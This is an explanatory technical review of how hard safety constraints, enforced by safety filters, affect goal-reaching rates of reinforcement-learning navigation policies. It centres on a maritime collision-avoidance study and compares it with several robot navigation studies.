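# The performance cost of hard safety constraints on learned navigation policies: goal-reaching rates before and after verification

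## What is a hard safety constraint, and how is its cost measured?

A navigation policy is a rule that maps what a vehicle or robot observes to its next movement. Reinforcement learning produces such rules by trial and error, mostly in simulation. A hard safety constraint on a policy is a condition, such as never colliding or never breaking a traffic rule, that must hold on every run, given stated assumptions about the vehicle and its surroundings. Engineers commonly enforce it with a safety filter, a component that checks each action the policy proposes and blocks or changes the unsafe ones. The filter can prevent collisions, but it can also stop the vehicle from reaching its destination. The performance cost of the constraint is the resulting fall in the share of successful trips.

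### Reinforcement learning for navigation

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts on an environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation of the current state and picks an action. The environment then returns a numerical reward and the next observation. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with a factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The agent starts with no knowledge of the task, so it has to try actions at random. Krasowski (2024) points out in the doctoral dissertation *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* that random exploration conflicts with any safety guarantee, which is why most training happens in simulators.

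Training runs in episodes. Each episode begins from a new starting situation and ends in success, failure or at a time limit, after which the simulator resets. Without the time limit, an agent stuck in a dead end would stay there and learn nothing.

In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, for example, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) trained an agent to steer a simulated container ship to a goal area about 4,500 m away while a second ship came close to its path. Each ship's state is its position, heading and speed. The agent observes 27 numbers, including its own speed and turning rate, the distance to the goal, the time left, and the distance and bearing of the other ship. It chooses from 49 actions, nearly all of which pair an acceleration with a turning rate. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 50 for a collision, 40 for coming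 to a halt, 25 for running out of time, and 5 for leaving the navigational area. Any of these five events ends the episode. Smaller terms at each step reward progress and penalise unusual speeds, detours and poor conduct towards the other ship. A step lasts 10 seconds and an episode at most 170 steps, or 1,700 seconds.

### Soft, probabilistic and hard constraints

The 50-point penalty for a collision is a soft constraint. It discourages collisions but does not prevent them, so a policy that gains enough reward elsewhere may still have a few. Other soft methods leave the reward unchanged and cap the average amount of violation, which does not limit violations in any single run. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2023), a survey and benchmark of the field, identifies the main advantage of soft constraints as needing no explicit model of the environment,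 because the agent learns from experience what is dangerous. The disadvantages are unsafe behaviour during training and no guarantee of safety afterwards, least of all in situations that training did not cover.

A probabilistic guarantee limits the chance of a bad event. It suits problems where disturbances or measurement errors can't be firmly bounded. Such a limit is hard to enforce one action at a time because it applies to the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with a 10% limit, in which a filter that judges each step separately approves one action and then another, but a policy that takes both exceeds the limit.

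A hard constraint has no such budget. In the classical form that Heck and colleagues describe, the filter blocks every action that has any positive probability of later leading to a bad state. They note that this may mean blocking most actions, which is why a hard constraint can reduce performance.

Krasowski illustrates the difference with three drawings of one task, in which a vehicle has to reach a goal while an obstacle moves across its path. With a soft constraint, the vehicle clips the obstacle slightly. With a probabilistic guarantee, it passes at a distance that is safe within a confidence bound. With a hard guarantee, it slows down, lets the obstacle pass in front, and arrives later. The sketch shows why one should expect some delay, but not how large it is in practice.

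The guarantee behind a hard constraint is proved on a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. It holds in the real world only if the model is conformant, meaning that its predictions cover everything the real system can do, including under disturbances. The model can be much cruder than reality as long as it overestimates the range of possible behaviour. To detect emergencies, Krasowski and Althoff treat the other ship as a moving point with a top speed of 10 m/s and a maximum acceleration of 0.045 m/s². The proof does not apply to a real ship that can exceed either limit.

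The run must also begin in a safe state from which the agent can remain safe. A ship that starts at full speed just short of another ship's hull may have no safe action left for a filter to choose. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formally requires that every safe starting state have a sequence of safe actions that keeps all later states safe. The ship study correspondingly assumes that none of the collision-avoidance rules applies yet when the episode begins. It also assumes that there are only two ships and that the agent observes the other ship without error.

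A guarantee covers only what the specification covers. The ship study's proof covers compliance with a formalised version of the COLREGS, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. Those rules require a last-minute manoeuvre that minimises risk but don't define minimal risk, so Krasowski and Althoff could not verify that their emergency manoeuvre meets this requirement. Their filtered ships had no collisions in the tests, but the proof does not guarantee this result.

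### How a filter checks an action

Krasowski and colleagues write the check as a function φ(s,a), which returns 1 if action a is verified safe in the current state s and 0 otherwise. To evaluate it, the filter typically computes a set that contains every state the action could lead to under the model. The result is 1 if every state in that set is safe and has at least one verified action. The second condition is needed because a crash can be unavoidable from a state where nothing has gone wrong yet. A car ten metres from a wall has not hit anything, but at high speed no action can prevent the crash, so the filter must reject any action that could bring the car to that state.

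The same requirement extends the guarantee from each step to the next. If the run starts in a state with at least one verified action and the filter allows only verified actions, then every later state also has a verified action, except the final state, which only has to be safe because no action follows it. The starting state matters only because this proof by induction begins there.

How far ahead the filter must check depends on the method. If engineers can compute in advance a region of states that the vehicle can always stay inside, the filter only checks whether the next states lie in that region. Otherwise, it predicts the motion over a fixed horizon and accepts the action if the predicted motion stays safe throughout and either finishes in a region already known to be safe or continues until the episode ends.

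Let A be the set of all actions, A_s(s) the set of actions that are in fact safe in state s, and A_φ(s) the set of those for which φ(s,a) = 1. Then

A_φ(s) ⊆ A_s(s) ⊆ A.

The provably safe actions are a subset of the safe ones because a result of 0 can mean either that the action is unsafe or that the proof failed. The predicted set of next states is deliberately too large, so it includes states that will never occur, and a single unsafe state among them is enough to give a harmless action a 0. An unsafe action cannot pass as long as the model is conformant.

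In the ship study, when the agent's ship meets another head-on, both must turn right, but the filter predicts that the other ship will hold its course. The filter therefore cannot verify some smaller turns that would have been safe, and the agent's ship has to turn further than it would if the filter accounted for the other ship's turn.

A permissive filter, for which A_φ(s) is close to A_s(s), blocks few safe actions, while a conservative filter blocks many. At the extreme, as Krasowski notes of urban intersections, a loosely drawn specification may leave standing still as the only verifiable action. The car would then avoid collisions but never reach its destination.

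All this describes online verification, which proves at each step that an action is safe from the agent's current state before the agent takes it. Offline verification examines a finished policy and tries to prove or refute its safety for all admissible states. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also treats these as the two main ways to guarantee safety. Offline verification is often impractical for vehicles because, as Krasowski observes, it requires determining every traffic situation a car might meet and repeating the verification after every policy update. It does not change the policy's actions, so it cannot by itself lower the goal-reaching rate. The performance cost comes from the changes that online verification makes to the vehicle's actions.

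There are three ways to make the change. Action masking removes unverified actions from the agent's options before it chooses. Action replacement lets the agent choose first and, if the check fails, substitutes a verified action that need not resemble the original. Action projection substitutes the verified action closest to the one the agent proposed. Terminology varies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "shield" for any module that masks, rejects or projects actions, while *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) gives "safety filtering" as another name for projection alone.

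### The measures

The central measure is the goal-reaching rate, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its goal within the time limit. This rate depends on how long the limit is. In the ship study, a direct run of 4,500 m at 8 m/s, the top of the desired speed range, takes about 560 seconds, roughly a third of the time allowed. A filter that delays a ship by a few minutes would therefore not change the rate, but under a tight limit the same delay would count as a failure.

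The goal-reaching rate also doesn't measure how the agent got there. A ship that breaks a traffic rule on the way and still arrives counts as a success, so part of an unfiltered policy's score may come from trips that the constraint forbids. Studies therefore report safety measures as well. The collision rate is the share of episodes that end in a collision. Rule violations are usually reported as a count, which depends on what is treated as one violation. Krasowski and Althoff add one for every encounter in which the ship had to give way and took no proper avoiding action, but one for every *time step* in which it failed to hold its course when the rules required it to. One long failure to hold course can therefore add more to the count than several failures to give way.

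The share of steps with intervention measures how much an agent relies on its filter, but it has no uniform definition, so figures from different papers are rarely comparable. For replacement and projection, Krasowski and colleagues count the steps in which the filter altered the action. Under masking, the agent never proposes a forbidden action, so they instead compare the size of the set of permitted actions during the episode with its size when the system is at rest in its target position. The ship study, which also uses masking, reports the share of steps in which an emergency controller took over. This understates the constraint, because a ship with right of way may only hold its course and speed, and those steps do not count as emergencies.

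Average episode length is a misleading measure of delay when it includes failed runs, because crashes end episodes early and lower the average, while timeouts last the maximum length and raise it. For example, two imaginary ship policies might each reach the goal in 90 of 100 episodes, taking 600 seconds on average when they succeed. If the first policy crashes after 350 seconds in each of the other ten episodes, its average episode length is 575 seconds. If the second times out at 1,700 seconds in each of its other ten, its average is 710 seconds. The second policy then appears more than two minutes slower, although its successful trips take the same time on average.

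Safety filters tend to produce this pattern because they prevent crashes, but some of the runs that would have crashed then stall instead. Averaging over only the successful episodes removes the distortion but introduces a milder one, because a filtered policy that succeeds only in easy scenarios will look quick. The fairest comparison of travel times uses only the scenarios that both policies complete. Krasowski and Althoff give a single average length for each policy, so these averages are weak evidence about delay, and the goal-reaching rates deserve more weight.

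### Three policies and one identity

Comparing a filtered policy with an unfiltered one is not enough to locate the cost, because the filter may be active only at deployment or during training as well. Three goal-reaching rates are needed. Let G_free be the rate of a policy that trains and runs without a filter. Let G_late be the rate of that same policy, with nothing relearned, once the filter is switched on at deployment. And let G_trained be the rate of a policy that learned with the filter active and runs under it. Then

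G_free − G_late = (G_free − G_trained) + (G_trained − G_late).

This decomposition splits the total fall in goal-reaching, G_free − G_late, into two losses that call for different remedies. The constraint loss, G_free − G_trained, is the fall that remains even when the agent trains with the filter. The mismatch loss, G_trained − G_late, is the further fall from adding the filter to a policy that trained without it. In the ship study, the rounded rates were 91% for G_free, 86% for G_trained and 48% for G_late, so the total fall of 43 percentage points consists of a constraint loss of 5 points and a mismatch loss of 38.

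Either part can be negative. The constraint loss is negative when the policy trained under the filter reaches the goal more often than the unfiltered one, which can happen if the filter lets runs that would have crashed reach the goal. The mismatch loss is negative when, with the filter on, the policy trained without it reaches the goal more often than the policy trained with it. A positive total can therefore include a gain in one part that is outweighed by a loss in the other.

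The reliability of the split depends on how closely the policies match. G_free and G_late come from the same trained network, so the filter alone accounts for the gap between them. G_trained comes from a separate training run, and any difference in reward, algorithm or amount of training will affect both parts of the split. Krasowski and Althoff trained two kinds of unfiltered agent. One had the same reward function as the agent trained under the filter, and the other lacked the term for conduct towards other ships. The figures above use the first for G_free because its reward matches. They trained each kind of agent ten times from different random seeds, for three million steps each time, and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of chance.

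Even with a perfect match, the constraint loss is an upper estimate of the loss that the filter makes unavoidable. G_trained is the goal-reaching rate that one learning algorithm achieved under the filter, and a better algorithm might find a policy that reaches the goal more often under the same filter.

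## How far does goal-reaching fall when verification is added after training?

In Krasowski and Althoff's ship study, adding the filter only after training reduced goal-reaching by about 43 percentage points in simulated encounters that the researchers built to be dangerous. The same policies lost only 2 to 5 points in encounters taken from recorded ship traffic. Interpreting the larger figure requires knowing what the filter does to a ship and how the researchers made the encounters.

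### From traffic rules to permitted actions

The COLREGS use ordinary language, which a program cannot check directly. Krasowski and Althoff therefore translated the rules for two power-driven ships into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. In this notation G means "at every future time step" and U means "until". The rule for a ship with right of way reads

G(keep ⇒ (no_turning U ¬keep)).

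Here "keep" is true while the ship has a duty to hold its course and speed, and "no_turning" is true while its course has changed by less than 10 degrees. In words, once the duty begins, the ship must not turn until the duty ends.

Under the rules for giving way, if a crossing encounter will last at least 60 seconds, the ship must turn right by at least 20 degrees within 130 seconds, and it must be off the collision course at some moment between 60 and 200 seconds after the start. Similar formulas cover head-on meetings and overtaking. Two ships are on a collision course if, at roughly their present velocities, they would pass within about two ship lengths of each other in the next 420 seconds.

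The emergency rule overrides all the others, and the rules for giving way override the duty to hold course. A statechart, a diagram of modes and the conditions for switching between them, encodes this order. The ship is always in exactly one mode, which determines the actions the mask allows. When no rule applies, the agent may take any ordinary action. When it has right of way, it may only hold its course and speed. When it has to give way, it may choose only turns that the filter can extend into a complete, compliant manoeuvre.

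To find those turns, the filter simulates each turn in the correct direction for 40 seconds and, if necessary, extends the search in 40-second segments up to a total of 200 seconds. A turn passes if the two ships never overlap, with a safety margin around the other ship, and are off the collision course at the end. The agent then has to follow its chosen turn for at least 40 seconds, or four time steps. If the encounter is still unresolved, it may choose only among the continuations that the search has verified, so one decision can commit the ship for more than three minutes.

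The filter also predicts every position that the other ship could reach within 180 seconds. If the agent's ship would enter that region by holding its course and speed, an emergency begins and a separate controller, which does not use the goal's position, takes over. This happens more often when the region is larger. The controller accelerates if the other ship is coming up from behind and a short burst of speed is certain to clear it. If the other ship is almost straight ahead and pointing towards the agent's ship, the controller turns the agent's ship by 90 degrees. Otherwise, it steers for a point behind the other ship's stern. The agent regains control only when the other ship is behind it, moving away and more than two ship lengths off.

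### Agents and constructed encounters

Dangerous encounters are rare in traffic data, so Krasowski and Althoff generated 2,000 of them. Both ships start 2,000 to 3,500 m from the point where they would come closest, at speeds between 3 and 7 m/s. The other ship keeps a nearly constant course and speed whatever the agent does. The goal area is only 400 by 60 m, so an agent that turns off course to avoid the other ship must then steer back to a small target. Krasowski and Althoff used a random 70% of the encounters for training and the remaining 600 for testing.

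All agents used small networks, with two layers of 64 neurons, and learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the policy. Two of the agents were unfiltered. The baseline agent had no reward term for conduct towards other ships, while the rule-reward agent received a penalty that depended on the other ship's bearing, distance and speed of approach. Krasowski and Althoff regard this approach as the state of the art for rule-aware navigation at sea. The safe agent trained under the filter with the same reward function as the rule-reward agent. That function also deducts half a point for using the emergency controller, but this deduction has an effect only when the filter is on.

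By the end of training, all the agents reached the goal in about 90% of episodes. The unfiltered agents collided in about 5% of episodes throughout training, while the safe agent never collided. The researchers then tested the baseline and rule-reward agents both with and without the filter, without retraining them. The results for the constructed encounters, averaged over the ten training seeds, were as follows:

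| Agent | Filter in test | Goal reached | Average episode | Collisions | Rule violations per episode | Steps under emergency control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | off | 86.8% | 566 s | 3.13% | 2.65 | – |
| Rule-reward | off | 90.7% | 544 s | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| Baseline | on | 44.0% | 678 s | 0% | 0 | 10.06% |
| Rule-reward | on | 47.6% | 702 s | 0% | 0 | 9.96% |
| Safe | on | 86.3% | 647 s | 0% | 0 | 6.18% |

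Krasowski and Althoff describe the drop as "approximately 40%", but that figure is in percentage points. The baseline agent's rate fell by 42.8 points and the rule-reward agent's by 43.1. Each agent lost nearly half of its successful trips, so the relative loss is larger. The reprint of the paper in Krasowski's dissertation has the same results. Its summary, that the approach works "without significantly impairing goal-reaching performance", is fair for the safe agent but would not be for the other two with the filter on.

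### Splitting the 43 points

The rule-reward agent's fall of 43.1 points consists of a constraint loss of 4.4 points and a mismatch loss of 38.7 points, so about nine tenths of the fall comes from adding the filter to a policy trained without it. Krasowski and Althoff attribute the mismatch loss to distribution shift. They suggest that the constraint loss arises because the safe agent often has to complete an avoiding manoeuvre before it can steer freely, which makes the task harder and leaves the agent less room to explore.

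The paper reports no measure of spread across the ten seeds for the deployment results and no significance test for the constructed encounters. The mismatch loss of 38.7 points is still hard to attribute to chance, but the constraint loss of 4.4 points is about the size of the effect of a single reward term. With the filter off, the baseline and rule-reward agents are 3.9 points apart, and they differ only in the penalty for poor conduct. If the baseline agent is used as the reference instead, the constraint loss shrinks to 0.5 points and the mismatch loss grows to 42.3, although part of that difference may come from the reward. With either reference, the study supports a very large mismatch loss and a small constraint loss, but it does not measure the constraint loss precisely.

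The rule-reward agent averaged 2.24 rule violations per episode, and the paper does not report how many of the agent's successful trips had none. The 4.4-point difference is therefore between a rate that includes only lawful arrivals and one that includes both lawful and unlawful arrivals.

With the filter off, 9.3% of the rule-reward agent's episodes failed, and collisions made up 2.85 percentage points of that. With the filter on, 52.4% failed, none of them through collisions. These ships ran out of time, stopped or left the navigational area. Krasowski and Althoff do not say how many failures had each cause, but episodes with the filter on lasted 702 seconds on average, against a limit of 1,700. Even if each successful trip took only 450 seconds, which is less than a ship needs to cover 4,500 m at its top speed of 9.5 m/s, at most 29% of all episodes can have timed out. At least 23% must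 have ended early because the ship stopped or left the area, and a longer time limit would not have prevented these failures.

The emergency controller controlled the ship for about 10% of steps when the filter was added after training, and about 6% when the agent had trained with it. In an episode of average length, these shares amount to roughly 70 and 40 seconds. Both are short relative to a trip of ten minutes or more, but the averages don't show how the emergencies were distributed, and they exclude other steps on which the mask restricted the ship. The agent trained with the filter evidently learned to avoid some emergencies, which its reward encouraged.

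Delay is best judged by comparing the unfiltered baseline agent with the safe agent, because they reached the goal at almost the same rate (86.8% and 86.3%). The safe agent's episodes lasted 81 seconds longer on average, or about 14%. Because the agents had different rewards and the baseline crashed in some episodes, this is only a rough indication that lawful passages take longer.

### Recorded traffic

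The second test used radio position reports from ships in three areas off the US coast in January 2019. Krasowski and Althoff found 49 encounters in which two ships' paths crossed and the ships came within 5,000 m of each other. In each encounter, the agent took the place of one ship, starting about 2,000 m before the closest approach with a goal about 2,000 m beyond it. The other ship followed its recorded track.

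| Agent | Filter in test | Goal reached | Average episode | Collisions | Rule violations per episode | Steps under emergency control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | off | 83.1% | 563 s | 0.41% | 0.75 | – |
| Rule-reward | off | 84.7% | 550 s | 0.41% | 0.82 | – |
| Baseline | on | 78.3% | 591 s | 0% | 0 | 2.35% |
| Rule-reward | on | 82.4% | 565 s | 0% | 0 | 1.84% |
| Safe | on | 78.2% | 630 s | 0% | 0 | 2.98% |

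Adding the filter after training lowered goal-reaching by 4.8 points for the baseline agent and 2.3 points for the rule-reward agent. The rule-reward agent's drop splits into 2.3 = 6.5 − 4.2. The mismatch loss is therefore −4.2 points, which would mean that training under the filter did harm, but the evidence for this is thin. With 49 encounters, 4.2 points is about two encounters per trained policy, and the difference between the safe agent and the filtered rule-reward agent is not statistically significant (p = 0.248, so a gap at least this large would turn up about a quarter of the time if there were no real difference). There is practically no gap between the safe agent and the filtered baseline agent (p = 0.951). The recorded encounters do show that the large advantage of training under the filter had disappeared.

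Krasowski and Althoff attribute this to the recorded encounters being less critical, and their other measurements are consistent with that explanation. The unfiltered agents broke the rules about a third as often as in the constructed encounters. Their collision rate was 0.41%, or two collisions in 490 runs. With the filter on, the emergency controller was in charge for about 2% of the steps, compared with 10% in the constructed encounters.

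The encounters were mild partly because of how they were selected. Two ships can cross paths and come within 5,000 m of each other without ever being on a collision course under the rules, which require a predicted passing distance of about two ship lengths. When no rule applies, the mask allows every ordinary action, so a policy trained without it behaves exactly as it did before. A filter added after training can therefore reduce goal-reaching only in encounters where it restricts the ship.

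The other ship's behaviour probably matters too. In the constructed encounters, it holds its course even when the rules require it to give way. An agent with right of way must also hold its course, so if the ships are converging, the situation can end only in an emergency. Krasowski reports from an earlier analysis of recorded traffic that most vessels on the open sea comply with the formalised rules, so a recorded track may already contain the avoiding action that the constructed ship never takes.

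The 43-point loss is therefore an estimate for ships already in serious trouble, with another vessel that does nothing to help. It does not measure how often a ship in ordinary service would miss its destination. Even the recorded encounters overstate that rate, because the researchers selected them as critical from a month of traffic. But the filter exists for dangerous encounters, and a ship that avoids the collision but then stops or wanders out of the area still needs someone to step in and get it to its destination.

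Under the conditions in which they had trained, all the agents reached the goal less often on the recorded encounters than on the constructed ones, by 3.7 points for the baseline agent, 6.0 for the rule-reward agent and 8.1 for the safe agent, even though collisions were easier to avoid on the recorded encounters. Some other difference from the training scenarios must have lowered their goal-reaching rates, but the paper does not identify it.

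### Limits of the ship study

The study is limited to two ships partly because the COLREGS can require a ship to hold its course for one vessel and turn for another at the same time, and they don't specify how to resolve the conflict. Until regulators do, nobody can prove compliance for three ships, and this study can't show how much a hard constraint would reduce goal-reaching in busy water. The reduction would probably be larger with more traffic, since each additional ship can only remove options.

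Assuming error-free observation probably also makes the drop in goal-reaching smaller, since a filter that allowed for position errors would need larger predicted regions and would intervene more often. All tests took place in simulation, with the same model of the agent's ship used in training, the filter and testing. Krasowski and Althoff name a real-world test as future work.

Two design choices may have affected the size of the loss. First, the agent chooses from a short list of discrete actions, which makes it feasible to verify each one but rules out small intermediate corrections. Second, the researchers set the deadlines and detection distances by hand. If the filter recognises an encounter too late, an emergency can interrupt an avoiding turn. The researchers suggest that theorem provers might one day show that given parameters prevent this, but they have no such proof, so other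 settings could have produced a different loss with the same rules.

### Later studies of ships and cars

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the three-way comparison on ships or road vehicles. In Krasowski's earlier work on cars, the agents trained under the filter, and goal-reaching fell slightly on highways and significantly at urban intersections. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) reports success rates for merging onto and leaving a highway, with almost no collisions during training, but compares its method with competing ones. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) makes compliance with the COLREGS a soft constraint by including it in the reward.

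*Sim2Sea* (2026) comes closer. Its agent steers a simulated vessel past moving obstacles along a coast and into a port, and a mask removes headings that would soon lead to a collision. The agent trained with this mask succeeded in 93% of runs on the coast and 90% in the port, compared with 83% and 77% for an agent whose reward encouraged compliance with the COLREGS. The masked agent did better, but the percentages are based on about 30 runs per scenario, so the gap on the coast is only three runs. The two agents also differ in more than the mask. A separate experiment removes only the mask, but its results are given as reward and episode length instead of goal-reaching, and no agent receives the mask only after training.

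Two other studies did add a filter to finished policies, and neither found a drop close to the 43-point fall. In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025), whose tasks include navigation on water, adding a filter after training eliminated collisions and raised every policy's success rate. The larger maritime test is in *JaxNaviSim* (2026), in which Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues trained policies to imitate recorded ships in the Singapore Strait, froze them, and added a safety layer. Across four anchorage regions and more than 21,000 test episodes, collisions fell from 20–45% of episodes to 1.1–3.4%, while goal-reaching changed by +0.1, −0.5, +0.8 and +3.8 points.

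In Pham and colleagues' simulator, a ship can hit another, carry on and still count as having arrived, so these gains do not come from preventing crashes that would have ended a run. In one region, the unfiltered policy reached its goal in 93.1% of episodes and collided in 45.1%, which is possible only if many episodes included both. The safety layer removed most of the collisions while ships kept reaching their goals.

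This result is consistent with the ship study because the layer is a much lighter constraint. It enforces no traffic rules and gives no guarantee. It assumes that neighbouring ships will keep their present velocity, and it intervenes when the policy's planned movements would bring two hulls into contact or when the ship makes little progress near its goal. Most of the surrounding vessels lie at anchor, so the forecast is usually right. The layer no longer reduces collisions when the neighbours' observed positions have independent errors of 10 m or more. Perhaps most importantly, when the layer intervenes, it picks the alternative that makes the most progress towards the goal among those it predicts to be free of collisions, whereas Krasowski and Althoff's emergency controller steers for the other ship's stern regardless of where the goal is.

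## When does a safety filter raise goal-reaching?

By preventing crashes, safety filters have raised goal-reaching rates by as much as 47 percentage points in tests on simulated and real robots. The largest gains came with policies that crashed in a third or more of their runs. But a high crash rate does not guarantee a gain, because a robot that avoids a crash may then stall until time runs out.

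### Counting gains and losses

Suppose the same policy runs twice from the same starting situations, once without the filter and once with it. If a collision always counts as a failure, each run ends in an arrival, a collision or some other failure, usually a timeout. Then

change in goal-reaching = collisions turned into arrivals + timeouts turned into arrivals − arrivals turned into failures.

Each term is a share of all runs, and "timeouts" covers every failure other than a collision. This accounting is simple arithmetic and does not come from any of the studies.

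The first term cannot exceed the collision rate of the unfiltered policy. In the ship study that rate was 2.85%, so preventing collisions could add at most 2.85 points to goal-reaching. For a policy that collides in 48% of its runs, the limit is 48 points. The second term cannot exceed the unfiltered timeout rate. If a policy reaches the goal in 90% of its runs without a filter, adding one can therefore raise that rate by at most 10 points but could lower it by as much as 90.

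Papers rarely report the outcome of each run, so the three terms usually can't be measured separately. The published totals still allow a coarser calculation, in which the gain in goal-reaching equals the fall in collisions minus the rise in other failures. If a filter lowers the collision rate by 30 percentage points and raises the timeout rate by 10, goal-reaching rises by 20 points.

Whether a filter raises goal-reaching depends on whether a collision counts as a failure. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports results under both definitions for a robot arm. The filter cut collisions from 65.6% to 27.3% of episodes. Task success, which ignores collisions, was 62.9% without the filter and 61.4% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Success without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%.

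### Agents that learn with a safety layer

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) reports large gains from BRSL (Black-box Reachability-based Safety Layer), a method for robots whose equations of motion are unknown. The researchers tested it in simulation on a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, and a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone. Each robot had to reach a randomly placed goal among random, stationary obstacles.

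Every tenth of a second, the agent proposes a short plan, eight steps long for the Turtlebot and eleven for the quadrotor. BRSL uses 500 time steps of recorded motion, instead of a model of the robot, to predict the region the robot could reach under the plan. If this region touches an obstacle, BRSL repeatedly adjusts the actions to move the region away. The adjusted plan must end with the robot at rest. If BRSL finds no such plan in time, the robot follows its last safe plan, which also ends in a stop. The safety guarantee assumes that the robot senses all obstacles accurately, that disturbances are bounded and that the recorded data represent how the robot moves.

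Selim and colleagues compared BRSL with three other safety methods and an unprotected baseline. RTS (Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard) restricts the agent to plans described by a few parameters. SECAS (Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces) corrects actions using a linear approximation of their effect on safety. SAILR (Safe Advantage-based Intervention for Learning Policies with Reinforcement) intervenes in the agent's choices but did not prevent every collision.

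| Method | Turtlebot: goal reached | Collisions | Mean speed | Quadrotor: goal reached | Collisions | Mean speed | Computing time per decision, quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRSL | 57% | 0% | 0.07 m/s | 76% | 0% | 3.6 m/s | 60 ms |
| RTS | 52% | 0% | 0.05 m/s | 66% | 0% | 3.3 m/s | over 200 ms |
| SECAS | 53% | 0% | 0.06 m/s | 59% | 0% | 3.2 m/s | 40 ms |
| SAILR | 48% | 7.3% | 0.07 m/s | 61% | 9.2% | 3.7 m/s | 45 ms |
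| Baseline | 42% | 48% | 0.08 m/s | 54% | 59% | 3.7 m/s | 21 ms |

The table compares different policies, not one policy with and without a filter. The BRSL agent started from random weights, trained with the safety layer active and received a penalty for proposing unsafe actions. The baseline used the same learning algorithm, TD3, without a safety layer. Selim and colleagues plot the rewards of RTS and SAILR during training, which suggests that those agents also trained with their own layers, but they do not state this explicitly.

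The comparison is therefore between G_free and G_trained, as there is no figure for G_late. The constraint loss is −15 points on the Turtlebot and −22 on the quadrotor, which is a gain on both robots. Some of this gain may have other causes, since BRSL also learns a model of the surroundings and uses it to plan several steps ahead.

On the Turtlebot, the baseline must have timed out in the remaining 10% of episodes, and BRSL in the remaining 43%. Collisions fell by 48 points, but arrivals rose by only 15 because timeouts rose by 33. The other protected Turtlebot agents timed out in 45% to 48% of episodes.

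The quadrotor's 22-point gain is less certain than the Turtlebot result. The baseline's arrival rate of 54% and collision rate of 59% add up to 113%, although an episode is supposed to end as soon as the drone arrives or crashes. At least one of the two figures must be wrong or measure something else, so they don't allow the same calculation.

Computing time matters because the robots had 100 ms for each decision. If a slow check forces a robot to fall back on an old plan, the robot may lose time or stop. BRSL stayed well below the limit on average, while RTS took about 100 ms on the Turtlebot and more than 200 ms on the quadrotor. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a much faster drone filter, which solves a small optimisation problem based on the nearest obstacle point and takes 0.09 ms on average.

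To test whether BRSL kept robots too far from danger, Selim and colleagues also placed the highest rewards right next to unsafe areas. A simulated point robot following a circular path was slower with BRSL than without protection (an average of 0.76 m/s against 0.86 m/s), but it could still collect reward close to the boundary. With BRSL, its mean reward rose from 73 to 118 and its collision rate fell from 11.4% to zero.

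### One policy, with and without the filter

*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) made the more direct comparison by adding a filter to finished policies. A simulated robot had to cross an unknown space using 23 distance readings from a laser scanner. The filter forbids turns that would make the robot hit an obstacle and limits each forward or backward movement to the free distance. Before deployment, a program proves that every possible state has at least one action that satisfies the rules, a property called realizability.

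The tests covered five policies: two fully trained, two from an intermediate stage of training, and one "unsafe" policy, which was Expert A without access to the scanner. Each result is an average over five seeds, with 100 runs per seed.

| Policy | Collisions without filter | Goal reached without filter | With collision rules | With loop rule added | With closest safe turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
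| Expert A | 3% | 87% | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| Expert B | 3% | 88% | 87% | 90% | 90% |
| Moderate A | 1% | 77% | 76% | 79% | 80% |
| Moderate B | 4% | 85% | 85% | 87% | 87% |
| Unsafe | 78% | 22% | 40% | 47% | 69% |

The filter eliminated collisions for the first four policies. The unsafe policy still collided in about 1% of runs under the two extended versions. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to obstacles that the scanner missed.

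For the first four policies, the collision rules changed goal-reaching by at most one point. These policies had few collisions to convert into arrivals, and the filter evidently spoiled few successful runs. The unsafe policy had far more to gain because it collided in 78% of runs, but the collision rules alone turned collisions into arrivals in only 18% of runs. In another 60%, the robot avoided the obstacle and then moved back and forth until time ran out.

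Two additions reduced this stalling. The loop rule forbids the robot from repeating a recent action in nearly the same position and orientation, which raised goal-reaching to 47%. The final version also uses projection to pick the closest permitted turn instead of any permitted action, which raised the rate to 69%. Together, the additions increased the gain from 18 to 47 points with the same policy and collision rules.

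The loop rule may also help with stalls that the filter did not cause. Expert A gained 5 points although it had collided in only 3% of runs, so at least 2 points must have come from runs that would have timed out. This is weak evidence, because such small differences are within the variation between seeds. The unsafe policy's large gain also needs caution, because the filter uses the laser scanner and the policy does not. The filter therefore supplies missing information as well as enforcing a rule, and a competent policy has much less to gain from it.

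A rule against stalling can also undermine the safety guarantee, because it may forbid the only safe action left. When Kim and colleagues combined a very coarse version of the loop rule with a long memory, the robot ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. A finer version caused no such failure in 500 episodes, but the formal check showed that one was still possible. The team used a version that passed the check. They list real-time computation as an open problem.

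In the second test, four simulated agents had to cross to opposite sides of an open area. They had not been trained to avoid one another and collided in 35–49% of runs. The filter eliminated these collisions and raised the success rate from 53–66% to 93–97%. The rise in success was at least four fifths as large as the drop in collisions, a much larger share than for the unsafe policy in the first test. Much of the difference is probably because other agents soon move out of the way, while a stationary obstacle stays between the robot and its goal.

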